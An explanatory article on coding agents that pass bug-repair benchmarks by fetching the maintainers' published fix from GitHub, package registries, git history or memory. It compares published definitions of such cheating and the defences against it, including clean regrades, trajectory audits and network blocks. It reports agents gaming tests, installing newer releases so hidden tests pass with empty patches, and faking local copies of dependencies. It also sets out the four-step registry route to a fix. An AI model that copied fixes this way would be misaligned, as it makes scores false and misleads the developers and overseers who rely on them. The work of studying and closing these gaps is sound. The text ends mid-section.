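# Coding agents that fetch the published fix: package registries, public code hosts, and the controls on them

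## Tasks made from bugs that have already been fixed

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a software task. To train and compare these agents, developers need thousands of tasks with answers that a machine can check. They usually get them from open-source projects, where users and maintainers have spent years publicly reporting bugs, fixing them and writing automated tests to show that the fixes work. A task builder can give the agent the code from before a fix, then run the project's own tests on the code the agent produces.

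The repair, however, is still public when the agent gets the task. An agent with network access can download it, copy it into the old code and pass the tests without diagnosing the bug. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists this as a recurring failure in training on repository repair. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that one model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on a widely used benchmark.

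### Code hosts and package registries

A code host is a public service that stores the source code of projects and the discussion around it. GitHub is the best known. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and a history of their saved states, called commits. A user who finds a bug opens an issue, a written report with its own number and page. A developer who has a fix opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line. If the maintainers accept it, they merge it into the main version of the code. Anyone can then read the change, the discussion that led to it, and the corrected files.

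Most people who use a library get it from a package registry and never look at its repository. A registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, is a public service that stores numbered versions of software packages. Every so often, the maintainers give the current code a version number and upload it to the registry as a release. A single command, such as `pip install pytest`, then fetches a release and installs it. Python releases mostly contain their source as plain text, so anyone who installs a package can also read its code.

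Packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, which the install command also fetches. An agent therefore has a legitimate reason to contact a registry, because a project's tests will not run if a dependency is missing. But the same registry also offers later releases of the library the agent is repairing (the target package), and those releases contain the fix.

### From a merged fix to a task

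*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later task builders followed. The team started with a list of the most downloaded PyPI packages and traced the top ones to their GitHub repositories, so every project in SWE-bench is on both a package registry and a code host. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the roughly 11,400 that were merged, resolved an issue and changed at least one test file.

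To turn a candidate into a task, the builder resets the repository to the base commit, the state to which the developer originally applied the repair. The text of the issue becomes the task description. Jimenez and colleagues left out any comment made after the pull request's first commit, because it might give away the solution. They then split the repair by file name. Changes to test files supply tests that are hidden from the agent, and the remaining changes form the reference patch, the benchmark's stored copy of the maintainers' fix.

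The builder then installs the old code, adds the hidden tests and runs them before and after applying the reference patch. The builder keeps a candidate only if at least one test goes from failing to passing. Tests that pass both times are used to check that the agent breaks nothing else. Of the 11,400 candidates, 2,294 remained.

Old code needs old dependencies, and the set a project needs changes over time. Test operators therefore usually run each task in a container, a self-contained copy of a small operating system with the project and its dependencies already installed, which they can start afresh for each run. *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on producing such tasks more cheaply, reports that the community settled on one container image per task. For SWE-bench, that means 2,294 images of several gigabytes each.

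A task enters the collection only if the trial run shows that the upstream fix (the maintainers' repair, in whatever form they published it) makes the hidden tests pass. An agent that obtains this fix therefore has an answer that is almost certain to pass, while an agent that writes its own repair may fail even if the repair is sound. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on scanning installed macOS applications in which agents followed the instruction and reported the name "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample", because the reference patch strips the ending, which the instruction never mentioned. Before Dan and colleagues corrected the instruction, an agent that copied the upstream fix would have passed the test that these agents failed.

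Three families of tasks come up throughout the literature:

- SWE-bench is the original Python collection, and its best-known subset, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks that remained after human engineers had screened out vague issues and over-strict tests, the last of four construction steps that *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) outlines.
- SWE-bench Multilingual extends the format to nine other languages or dialects, among them C, Java, Go and Rust, with 300 tasks from 42 repositories, by the count in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026).
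- SWE-Bench Pro, by Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 larger tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public, with reference patches that average 107 lines over about four files; the revised public set of Dan and colleagues keeps 642.

Training collections are built the same way on a larger scale. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process in *SWE-rebench*, using a language model to draft the installation instructions from each project's files. They started with about 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. At that scale nobody reads each task, and the hidden tests are nearly the only check on the work.

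### The agent loop, the score and the reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides an agent into a language model and a harness. The model only takes in text and returns text. The harness is the ordinary code around it. The harness starts a history with the task description and sends it to the model with a list of available tools. If the reply contains a tool call, typically a shell command, the harness executes the command, appends the output to the history and queries the model again. The run ends when a reply contains no tool call. The full record of text, commands and output is the run's trajectory.

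In this loop, the agent runs tests and downloads files the same way, by issuing a command. A download can succeed only if the harness gives the container the network access it needs.

After the run, a grading script adds the hidden tests to the agent's version of the code and runs them. The task counts as resolved if all the required tests pass, and as failed otherwise. In an evaluation, the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

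In reinforcement learning the same outcome becomes a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model attempts each task several times, and an update to the model then makes the better attempts more likely in future. *MiMo-V2.6* gives the basic arithmetic. For attempt *i* with reward *R*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*,

where *R̄* is the mean reward over all attempts at that task. Xiaomi's training run used 16 attempts per task. Suppose four of them pass. The mean is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing attempt −0.25. Suppose further that one of the four downloaded the upstream fix. Its reward is also 1, and unless something other than the tests examines the trajectory, the update strengthens the download exactly as much as it strengthens the three repairs that the model worked out.

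*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, notes that test-based rewards evaluate only the final state of the repository. They can establish that a patch passes the tests, but not how the agent obtained it.

An evaluation that rewards copying produces a misleading score, which a stricter rerun can correct, but training that rewards copying changes the model itself. Gui argues that today's models picked up the habit in training environments where the answer leaked. The evidence is indirect, because Gui observed finished models searching for answers in a sealed container and could not see how they were trained, but the explanation is plausible given the arithmetic above.

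### Four dates

Any task of this kind has a history that four dates mark out.

| Date | What happens | Where the fix is public |
|---|---|---|
| Base commit | The project is in the state that the agent will later receive | Nowhere, except perhaps as a proposal in an open pull request |
| Merge | The maintainers accept the fix into the main line | Code host |
| First release with the fix | The maintainers publish a version that contains it | Code host and package registry |
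| Run | The agent gets the task | Code host and package registry, often for years by now |

One case in *MiMo-V2.6* is a task from pytest, a popular Python testing tool, about imports that failed on Windows because the program had converted file paths to lower case. The agent received code from before the fix, but by the day of the run the registry had pytest 5.4.3, which included the fix. The agent installed that version and read its source. The corrected files were also on GitHub, so blocking only one of the two services would have left the fix available from the other.

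Some projects have no release date, because an application that people use through a website may never appear on a registry. The project then publishes its fix only on the code host. There is often another copy, though, because public benchmarks publish their own answers. The SWE-bench dataset includes the reference patch and the hidden tests, and Jain reports that one agent came across a mirror page that displayed both.

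The fix is always merged before the task is made, because the merged change supplies the hidden tests and the reference patch. Agents can therefore retrieve the fix from a task's first day, even for the fresh tasks that Badertdinov and colleagues collect continuously so that models cannot have trained on them. If the project has not yet published a release with the fix, the code host is the only source. Tasks from private code are an exception. Deng and colleagues obtained 18 codebases from start-ups for a commercial set of 276 tasks, and those repositories are not on any public page.

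Limiting an agent to information from before a chosen date requires finding that date first. SWE-bench lists the base commit and the date the developer opened the pull request, but not the merge date or the first release with the fix.

The container's build date can also matter. Jain describes a task from SWE-bench Multilingual based on a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The container image and the copy of jq installed on its operating system were both newer than the fix. The agent could not reproduce the bug with that copy, so it concluded that the issue had already been fixed and started searching for the fix.

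### Learned in training or fetched during the run

Contamination means that the answers to a test reach a model by a route the test does not allow. In the papers that introduced these benchmarks, the word referred to training data. A model trained on most of GitHub may have seen the upstream fix and may reproduce it from memory. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on tasks from before and after 2023. When given the right files to edit, Claude 2, their strongest model, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. They judged it unlikely that models "cheat" by writing out a later version of the code, but with so few successes in either group, the comparison could hardly have revealed much. The models in those experiments could not retrieve the fix during a run, because they received a prompt and returned a patch, with no shell or network access.

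Once agents had both, they could also obtain the answer while working on the task, which is called run-time contamination, as opposed to training-time contamination. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) separate the two when they classify trajectories, with one label for code that the agent fetches from upstream sources and another for code that it reconstructs from memory. They use a further label for fixes left in the container's own git history, which the agent can find without network access.

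A safeguard against memorisation may do nothing to prevent retrieval, or the reverse. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms. They reasoned that this legal risk would keep the code out of commercial training sets. But a licence does not stop a download, and Dan and colleagues later found a model copying reference solutions to these tasks from GitHub. Dan and colleagues cut their containers off from everything except the model, which they say prevents retrieval during the test but does not address memorisation. Ludwig and colleagues also treat memorisation as something that no environment setting can block.

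The two kinds also leave different evidence. A download appears in the trajectory as a command with an address and usually some output, so a reviewer can point to it. Recall may leave no trace except a patch that closely resembles the original.

A model can both recall a fix and try to download it. Gui reproduces a run in which the model GLM-5.3-Flash had to repair a video decoder in FFmpeg, a large media-processing project. The model's reasoning mentioned a fix that it recalled from the upstream code, and its next command tried to download the corrected file from GitHub. It had used its memory of the fix to work out where to look for a published copy. The download failed because the container had no network connection. A search of the local repository for later commits also failed, and the model then worked out a repair from the code.

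## When reading outside code counts as taking the answer

Three papers from 2026 offer definitions that help determine whether the model in the FFmpeg run cheated. The attempted download would count against the model under all three, but they differ on the recalled fix and on several other things that agents commonly do.

### Three published definitions

Ludwig and colleagues use the term agentic shortcutting for an action that satisfies a benchmark's checks although the agent has not independently done the task as intended. They sort such actions by where the agent got its material:

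- Upstream sources include much more than the corrected code. The label covers the project's issues, comments, pull requests and binaries, and any download of the project as a package.
- Local git history means commits later than the base commit that the task builder left in the container. The agent may read the base commit and everything before it.
- Memory counts only if the agent acts on it, for instance by writing remembered upstream code into a file. Speculating about what the upstream code looks like does not count.
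- A last label catches everything else, such as searching the installed packages for a newer copy of the library, or the disk for the reference patch.

The agent's motive doesn't matter under these rules, so opening the upstream repository counts as a shortcut even if the agent does it only to check a repair it has already written. A shortcut counts as successful if the information plausibly helped, and as an attempt otherwise. The labels therefore cover more than the definition does, because a blocked download counts as an attempt even though it satisfies no check.

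Gui defines cheating by the kind of information an agent reaches, rather than its source. An agent cheats when it reaches information from after the base commit, or information that encodes the answer. Gui then ranks violations by how far they depart from what an engineer could legitimately reach. Looking through later commits is the mildest, including fetching them from the live upstream project. Recovering deleted commits from git's internal storage is worse, and scanning the disk outside the repository is the worst. This ranking measures how intrusive an action is, which has little to do with its effect on the score, so downloading the upstream fix, which almost guarantees a pass, ranks as milder than a fruitless search of the installed packages.

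Gui also exempts two things that Ludwig and colleagues penalise. One is recall, because the model already had the knowledge when the run began. The other is listing the full project history with a routine command such as `git log --all`, even if later commits appear.

*The Verification Horizon* has a table of seven behaviours, each with a definition and the evidence that would reveal it. Four concern the tests and the grading, such as weakening an assertion or writing code that only handles the visible test inputs. The other three are ways of obtaining the fix. Solution artifact retrieval means getting an explicit solution, such as the diff (the line-by-line record of a change) from a pull request. External fix lookup means searching outside sources, including issue pages and package archives, for information specific to the solution. Repository-history mining means using the local history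 to reconstruct a future fix. The Qwen Team calls all seven "hacking-susceptible", so these behaviours are reasons to suspect hacking but don't prove it, which explains why even a plain `git log` is listed as evidence.

| Action | Ludwig and colleagues | Gui | *The Verification Horizon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the fix from a code host | Counts | Counts, lowest severity | Counts |
| Searching installed packages for a newer copy | Counts | Counts, highest severity | Not listed |
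| Running `git log --all` | Counts | Honest work | Warning sign |
| Writing a recalled fix into the code | Counts | Honest work | Not listed |
| Downloading an older release of the target package | Counts | Only if it encodes the answer | Only if it contains the fix |

The definitions agree on the central case, in which the agent obtains the upstream fix during the run from outside the material it was given and bases its patch on that fix.

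### What a copied pass can prove

The objection to such runs depends on what people take a score to mean. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, note that developers and users can rely on evaluations to track what models are capable of and to inform decisions. For scores on repository repair, the argument runs as follows:

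1. People read a score as evidence that the agent can work out a repair from the issue and the old code.
2. An agent that copies the upstream fix passes whether or not it could have worked out the repair.
3. A pass obtained by copying is therefore not evidence of that ability.

NIST, the centre's parent agency, states the general requirement behind the first premise, that tasks and scoring must measure what the evaluator intends and resist subversion by the model.

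The second premise holds because the upstream fix has already passed the hidden tests, whereas a repair the agent writes itself has not. For *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects and checked patches against the tests that the maintainers had added with each fix. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the reported failure in 90.2% of cases, but about a third of those patches failed the maintainers' tests.

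One of the bugs was a crash in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. A patch that rejects endpoints of different types would stop the crash, but it would also reject `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP deliberately accepts and the maintainers' test checks. An agent that copied the maintainers' change would pass this test without considering whether `range()` should accept endpoints of different types.

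The loss of evidence can be expressed as a ratio. A pass supports the claim that the agent can derive the repair to the degree that

P(pass | it can derive the repair) ÷ P(pass | it cannot)

exceeds 1. Suppose that, without access to the fix, an agent with the ability passes 90% of the time and an agent without it 5% of the time. The ratio is 18, so a pass is strong evidence. If both agents copy the fix and both pass 99% of the time, the ratio is 1, and a pass leaves the observer exactly as uncertain as before.

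An agent that copied a fix may still have been able to do the work itself. One model tested by Ludwig and colleagues passed 87.7% of runs with network access, and a shortcut had helped in 63.9% of all runs. Without the network it still passed 75.1%, though some of those passes came from memory, so it had evidently downloaded many answers it did not need. *The Verification Horizon* counts every copied pass as a failure in its "clean" score, which is therefore a cautious figure that may be well below what the model could do unaided.

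### Objections from engineering practice

Engineers routinely read other people's code. If a library they depend on has a bug, they check whether a newer version fixes it, and they may backport the fix (apply it to the older version they still use). An agent that does the same is working as a competent engineer would. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), who work on evaluations at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, have some sympathy with this view. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, they call searching the web for context a vital ability and argue that blocking it would make the agent being tested less like the one people actually use.

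This objection challenges the first premise, and its strength depends on whose bugs the agent will be fixing. A company that maintains an old copy of a public library may well find that somebody has already published the fix, in which case the agent should fetch it. But a developer with a bug in their own code, or a maintainer with a new bug report, has no upstream fix to fetch, and so can learn almost nothing from a score earned largely by downloading fixes.

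Such a score would not be a good measure of research skill either. Le and colleagues point out that search engines index public issues and security advisories within hours, and that in a benchmark of historical bugs the fix is at most one web query away. In real research, an engineer usually does not know in advance that the answer exists, let alone that it matches the code in front of them. Le and colleagues recommend switching web tools off by default, and on only when the benchmark is meant to measure tool use, which seems right. A benchmark for backporting would be useful, but it should be labeled as one and include cases where the fix is hard to find or does not fit the code.

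A related objection is that adapting a fix takes skill, since the agent may have to find a few relevant lines in a release that differs from its own copy in hundreds of places. How much skill depends on what the agent fetched. The maintainers' diff applies to the base commit without changes, while a file from a release two years later needs more adapting.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that 59.99% of all attempts passed in training runs of one Qwen model. The pass rate was 72.34% among attempts that retrieved an explicit solution and 61.69% among those that only looked up information about the fix. These are weak associations. Agents may search more when a task is hard, in which case the figures understate how much the search helped. Either way, people don't take the score to measure skill at adapting a fix.

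The third objection is that nobody told the agent not to look up outside solutions. Ludwig and colleagues' default prompt neither permits nor forbids this, but it does tell the agent that it has a full Linux shell and can install any missing tool. An agent that installs a newer release of the target package has therefore broken no stated rule. This partly defends the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't make the score valid.

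### Invalid measurement and disobedience

The word "cheating" combines two separate charges, that the pass does not measure what people think it measures and that the agent did something it was told, or should have known, not to do. The UK's AI Security Institute covers both in one definition, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026). Under this definition, an action is cheating if it is "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" and the agent takes it to reach its goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit.

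Invalidating the measurement and disobeying the prompt are separate faults, and a run can have either one alone. Under the default prompt, an agent that downloads the fix invalidates the measurement but breaks no instruction. If the prompt forbids downloads and the agent tries one anyway, but the network blocks it and the agent then works out a repair itself, the agent has disobeyed but its pass is still valid. An evaluator who wants a reliable score can keep that run, though one who wants to know whether the agent respects instructions should be worried by it.

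Intent matters only to the second charge. An agent that lists the project history for ordinary reasons and happens to find the fix has done nothing wrong, which seems to be why Gui exempts `git log --all`. But if the agent then uses the fix, its pass is as worthless as evidence as if it had searched for the fix deliberately. The same is true of the agent that came across a mirror page with the reference patch. Gui's exemption is reasonable in a study of how models behave but would be a mistake in a rule for computing scores. Ludwig and colleagues also consider intent in their rules. Their judges, which are language models, let an agent list branches and tags unless its reasoning shows that it is looking for the fix.

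An explicit instruction changes only the second charge. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts that forbids using online solutions or hints specific to the task. In early tests, this reduced the behaviour but did not end it. They still thought the sentence worthwhile because it made the rule clear, so they could fairly penalise the agent for breaking it. In training, however, the first charge is enough to justify withholding the reward. A developer who wants a model that can repair new bugs has no reason to reinforce downloading the fix, whether or not a rule forbade it.

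### Hard cases

The reply about unfixed bugs suggests asking, in doubtful cases, whether the material would still be available if nobody had fixed this bug. If it would, an engineer with a new bug could use the same kind of material, so a pass that relies on it is some evidence of how the agent would do on new bugs. If the material exists only because the maintainers have already fixed the bug, the agent has taken the answer. This test covers only whether the pass is valid evidence, since whether the agent also disobeyed depends on its instructions.

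Reading a dependency's source code clearly doesn't count as taking the answer. If a project calls a function in another library, an engineer often has to read that function to see what goes wrong, and its code is available whether or not the bug has been fixed. Adams and colleagues found it awkward to block GitHub, partly because they did not want to discourage agents from studying dependencies. Ludwig and colleagues likewise apply their upstream label only to the project under repair, not to its dependencies.

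Fetching an older release of the target package is harder to classify. Adams and colleagues show a run on a SWE-bench Verified task from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The agent tried to download astropy 4.3 from the registry and print the relevant file to see how a function named `_cstack()` had looked "before the recent changes". The command ended with exit code 127, which means that the Unix shell could not find a program, so the agent did not read the file in this step. Adams and colleagues present the run as an example of scraping for reference solutions, but they do not show whether the function in version 4.3 was correct.

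The case depends on whether the old file already contained the bug. If it did, the file would have given nothing away, but if a later change introduced the bug, the file held working code and would have been close to a complete answer. Even so, any engineer could have used that answer on the day the bug appeared, because comparing a broken version with the last good one is a standard way to diagnose a regression (a fault introduced by a later change). The rules of Ludwig and colleagues give an odd result here, because they forbid downloading the old release as a package but allow the agent to read earlier commits, where it would normally find the same code.

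Le and colleagues describe a run in which this kind of search succeeded. The project was bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages, and the bug report mentioned that an earlier issue, number 56, had come back. The agent searched the local history for that number, found the commit that had fixed the issue, and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues class this as leakage, though they concede that a developer with the same task would have done the same. On the test proposed here, the run is legitimate as long as the commit came before the bug. The pass shows that the agent can use a project's history to repair a regression, a skill it could apply to new regressions.

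A fix from a related project raises a different problem. In another run that Le and colleagues report, Claude Code had to repair xz, a Go package for compressed files, whose `ReadUvarint` function could be made to read input without limit. The agent ran with its default settings, which include web access. After reading the bug description, it made four web fetches about the function, and the last retrieved what Le and colleagues call "the upstream patch commit". Eleven turns later, the agent reported that its repair followed the approach of the fix in the Go standard library, and cited the address it had fetched. The agent's patch passed every test that Le and colleagues mention.

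It is unclear from their account which project the commit belonged to. If it was the fix to xz itself, the agent took the answer, on every definition above. But the agent credited the standard library, the collection of packages that comes with the Go language, so the commit may have been a fix to a similar function there. In that case the agent applied a known fix from one project to another. If the Go fix was already public when xz still had the bug, the maintainers of xz could have done the same, and the run would be evidence of a real skill, although a narrower one than diagnosing the fault from scratch. The upstream label used by Ludwig and colleagues would not apply to such a run, because it covers only the project under repair. Their catch-all label probably would, since judges applying it look for any search for an external solution. The safest course for an evaluator is to record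 such runs separately.

The smallpt case is even further from copying. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of command-line tasks, most of which have no published fix. One task involves path tracing, which produces images by following the paths of light. According to Adams and colleagues, an agent looked for solved problems similar to this one and found smallpt, a very small path tracer, on its author's website. The program had inspired the task but was not the solution. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because relating a problem to solved ones is a central part of software engineering.

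They contrast it with a run on another task from the same benchmark, in which an agent had to extract the moves from a video of someone playing the text adventure *Zork I*. The agent searched a speedrunning website for the moves in that recording. Both agents searched the web, but a list of the moves would have been the whole answer, whereas smallpt left most of the work still to do.

Recall from training fails the test, because the model could only have learned the fix after somebody had written it. A pass based on recall is no better as evidence than one based on a download, so Ludwig and colleagues are right to count it when judging validity. It is harder to establish that the agent disobeyed. Their stricter prompt forbids the agent to recall upstream code, but a model cannot easily separate its general knowledge of a library from its memory of a particular fix. Reviewers have trouble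 with the distinction too. With the network off, when memory was almost the only shortcut that still worked, human reviewers and the model judges agreed on whether a shortcut had succeeded in only 70% of runs. Gui's exemption avoids these difficulties but leaves some contaminated passes in the count.

The same command can be suspicious on one task and routine on another. Gui's most severe category includes queries about installed packages, because agents use them to look for a newer copy of the source. But one of Gui's tasks was a build failure in FFmpeg, whose configuration script could not link to an installed library. Every model queried the installed packages on this task, including Claude Opus 4.8, which triggered no other flag on any of the 20 tasks. Gui considers these queries ordinary engineering, since repairing a build script requires checking what is installed. A filter that matched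 commands alone would have flagged every model for this routine work.

For other tasks, the proper solution is to install a newer version. *VulnBump* (2026) has agents replace vulnerable dependencies in real projects, and *Update from Hell* (2026) has them repair projects that a dependency upgrade has broken. In both, the newer release is part of the assignment, and the agent's own work is in the project that uses it.

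*SWE-CHAIN* (2026) asks an agent to write a library's successive releases. The agent starts with one release and a description of what the next should do, writes that next release, and then moves on to the one after it. One chain takes pytest from version 8.0.0 to 8.3.5 in 12 steps, and the maintainers published all of those releases long ago. The benchmark's instructions forbid agents to access or copy the released source, and its environment disables package installation and blocks registry domains such as pypi.org. Installing pytest 8.3.5 is routine maintenance for a project that uses pytest to run its tests, but it would give an agent on this chain the finished code for all 12 steps.

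## Installing or vendoring a newer release of the library under repair

Agents need package registries to install dependencies, so an evaluator who blocks the code host may still let agents download later releases from a registry. In *VulnBump*, where agents replace vulnerable dependencies, the containers can reach package registries but not GitHub or several mirrors of its files. The task requires registry access, but the same setup in a bug-repair benchmark would let an agent install the fix with one command.

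### From a package name to the repaired file

The route takes four steps:

1. The agent finds out which version of the library it has. The repository's configuration files or the installed package usually give the number. Some projects calculate it from git tags, the labels that mark releases in a project's history. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, keep the tags from before the base commit in their training containers so that these projects still build.
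2. The agent lists the versions on the registry. For example, `pip index versions sphinx` prints those of Sphinx, a program that generates documentation.
3. It picks a version published after the base commit and downloads it, with or without installing it.
4. It opens the file that the issue concerns and compares it with its own copy. The fix is somewhere among the differences.

In one example from *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent had to remove a wrong return type from the documentation that Sphinx generates for classes. It reasoned that "the issue is likely fixed in later versions" and then queried the registry for a list of versions. Xiaomi's team classes this as a precursor to copying. A list of version numbers contains no code, so the command alone would not have invalidated a pass.

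To find a fix on a registry, an agent needs only the package name, which is in the repository's own configuration. Finding it on a code host usually takes more information, such as the issue number, pull request or commit identifier. Each release also normally contains every change that the maintainers merged into that line of development before publishing it. An agent that doesn't know when the bug was fixed can therefore download the newest release and will nearly always find the fix there, unless the maintainers have since rewritten that part of the library.

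This also means that rewording the issue does not stop an agent from fetching a newer release, since the agent only needs to know which library it is working on, such as Sphinx. Zhao and colleagues have a language model rewrite the original issue and pull request into a new problem statement, and Xiaomi's team does something similar when a pull request has no adequate issue. The new wording can defeat a GitHub search for the issue's exact text, a search that *The Verification Horizon* records agents making.

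### One install of pytest

The pytest task in *MiMo-V2.6* is a complete example of this method. On Windows, imports of `conftest.py` files, which hold a project's shared test set-up code, failed because of lower-case paths. Windows treats `Tests` and `tests` as the same folder, but Python treats them as different module names.

The agent's reasoning mentioned GitHub and pytest's changelog as places where it might find a more recent fix. A changelog lists the changes that maintainers make in each release, so it can show which release first contained a repair. *MiMo-V2.6* does not identify that release. The agent installed version 5.4.3 and did not have to identify it either, because it only needed a release that came after the repair.

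The pytest project uses pytest to run its own tests. Once the agent installs version 5.4.3 over the copy in the container, its test runs may check the released code instead of the code it is editing.

An agent can also install the fix by accident. If it is repairing pytest and installs a recent plugin that requires a recent pytest, `pip` upgrades pytest too, which brings the fix into the container. A pass that comes from the upgraded copy is as invalid as one from a deliberate download.

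### What each registry delivers

Whether the agent can read the fix depends on what the maintainers upload, which differs from one programming language to another.

| Language and registry | What an install downloads | Can the agent read the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Python (PyPI) | A ready-to-install archive or a source archive | Yes, except for compiled parts, which need the source archive |
| JavaScript and TypeScript (npm) | Whatever files the publisher chose to include | Often, though some packages contain only compressed code |
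| Go (module proxy) | The source of one version of the module | Yes |
| Java (Maven Central) | Bytecode | Only with a decompiler or a separate source archive |
| Rust (crates.io) | Source code | Yes |

**Python.** A wheel, Python's ready-to-install archive, is a zip file. If a project is written only in Python, its wheel contains the same readable files that the maintainers edit. Projects such as scikit-learn and Matplotlib also have parts in C, C++ or similar languages, which the wheel contains as machine code. To read a fix in those parts, the agent has to download the source archive, which most projects publish alongside the wheels.

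A release may also include tests. Astropy, one of the projects in SWE-bench, ships its tests inside the package so that users can run them after installing it. The hidden tests for an astropy task come from the same pull request as the fix, so a later release is likely to contain both.

**JavaScript and TypeScript.** An npm package often contains generated code instead of the files in the repository. Compiling TypeScript to JavaScript removes the type annotations but leaves the logic readable. Minification, which shrinks code so that web pages load faster, makes the code harder to read by shortening names to a letter or two and removing line breaks. An agent can still work out a fix from minified code, but it cannot paste that code into a TypeScript repository. Some packages also include source maps, which link generated code to the original and may contain the full original source.

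**Go.** Go programs compile from source, so the module proxy, Go's equivalent of a registry, has to serve source. The archives normally include test files. The proxy can also serve a single commit under an automatically generated version number, so a fix may be available there as soon as the maintainers merge it. A task builder therefore can't assume that the proxy is safe just because no release contains the fix yet.

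Dan and colleagues count four Go repositories in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. These repositories hold applications, which most users download as finished programs, but their source can still be on the module proxy because the proxy handles any public Go module the same way.

A Java release contains bytecode, the instructions that the Java virtual machine runs. A decompiler can turn bytecode back into code that resembles the original source, without the comments and sometimes without the original variable names. Maven Central, the main Java registry, also asks publishers for a separate source archive. An ordinary build does not download this archive, and a publisher who cannot supply the source may upload a placeholder.

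Cargo, Rust's package manager, downloads source code and compiles it on the user's machine. It keeps an unpacked copy of the source in a local folder, where an agent can read it.

C has no dominant registry. Programs such as jq come from the operating system's package manager, which normally installs a compiled program and offers the source separately. The original SWE-bench is more exposed than most collections, because all its projects are on PyPI and most of the code is plain Python.

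### Three ways to use the newer release

An agent that has the newer release can leave it installed, copy its code into the repository, or read the fix and write it out by hand.

An agent can install a newer release of the library and leave it installed, without editing any code. A Python task container usually has the project installed in editable mode, where the installed package is only a pointer to the repository, so the tests run whatever code the agent has written there. Installing a release replaces the pointer with a complete copy of the library. The tests may then load that copy, in which case the hidden tests pass even though the repository still has the bug.

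Installing a newer release doesn't always work. If Python starts in a folder that contains the package, it uses the repository's version instead of the installed one. A grading script that reinstalls the project from the repository before running the tests would also restore the pointer to the repository.

Vendoring means copying another project's code into one's own repository, and developers can have good reasons to do it. `pip`, for example, includes copies of the libraries it depends on because it needs them to run and so can't install them itself first. In a repair task, the agent vendors a later version of the library it is supposed to repair, overwriting either one file or the whole package directory.

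An agent that copies the published fix by hand changes only the lines it needs and adapts them to the older code. The resulting patch can be identical to one from an agent that worked out the fix on its own, particularly if the fix is only a line or two.

| Use of the newer release | Graded in the agent's own container | Clean regrade |
|---|---|---|
| Left installed, repository unchanged | Passes if the tests load the installed copy | Fails, because the patch is empty |
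| Code vendored into the repository | Passes if the newer code fits the rest of the project | Passes on the same condition |
| Fix written out by hand | Passes if the agent adapts it correctly | Passes on the same condition |

### Grading the container or grading the patch

In a clean regrade, Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes to the repository as a patch, apply the patch to a fresh copy of the task's container image and run the grading script there. The newer package stays in the old container, so an agent that only installed a release submits an empty patch. They confirmed that an empty patch fails all 642 tasks in their revised set.

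Zhao and colleagues use much the same procedure and also remove unsupported binary changes from the patch. This would probably strip out the compiled part of a vendored wheel, but the readable Python files would stay in.

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness graded each run in the container the agent had used. It first restored the test files but not the other programs in the container, and Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could earn a full score without editing any source files. After they blocked network access, they also found that some agents made fake local copies of dependencies they could not download. These runs passed in the agents' containers but failed when regraded in a clean environment, because the patch did not include the fake files.

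A falsified library inside the patch would survive the regrade, so Dan and colleagues also audit the patches, looking for, among other things, a large new directory that imitates a third-party library. A similar check could catch an agent that vendors an entire release, because the release would be far larger than a typical reference patch. It would probably miss a single overwritten file, and it could not catch a fix the agent wrote out by hand.

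Regrading in a fresh container also helps honest agents. In a comparison of three harnesses, Dan and colleagues graded runs in the agents' own containers. In two of the harnesses, the agent's path led to a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, than the one the grading script used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a compiled module with its own copy, the grading script crashed on the module, and the run counted as a failure. A fresh container would have had the original module.

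A sound patch that legitimately needs a new package will fail the regrade, because the fresh container doesn't have that package. This should be rare in bug-repair tasks, since the task builder has already checked that the reference patch passes with what the image contains.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish verifier exploitation, in which an incorrect solution earns a reward because the agent has interfered with the tests or their environment, from solution leakage, in which the agent recovers the upstream fix. A clean regrade works well against much verifier exploitation. Grading the patch alone cannot detect solution leakage, because the patch may be correct, so they also inspect the trajectories.

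Their inspection covers searches for the target repository, clones and fetches, downloads of patches or raw files, and access to the exact fixing commit. These are all ways to get the fix from a code host, so an inspection limited to them would miss a command that installs a newer release from a package registry. Dan and colleagues describe broader scans, which look for any fetch that returned content and for writes to package directories.

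### Version skew

A newer release contains the fix and everything else the maintainers changed in the meantime. The main reason vendoring can fail is version skew, the mismatch that occurs when code from one version has to work with code from another.

A task counts as resolved only if three conditions hold at once. Zhao and colleagues write this as a reward, which simplifies to

*r* = *a* × *f* × *p*.

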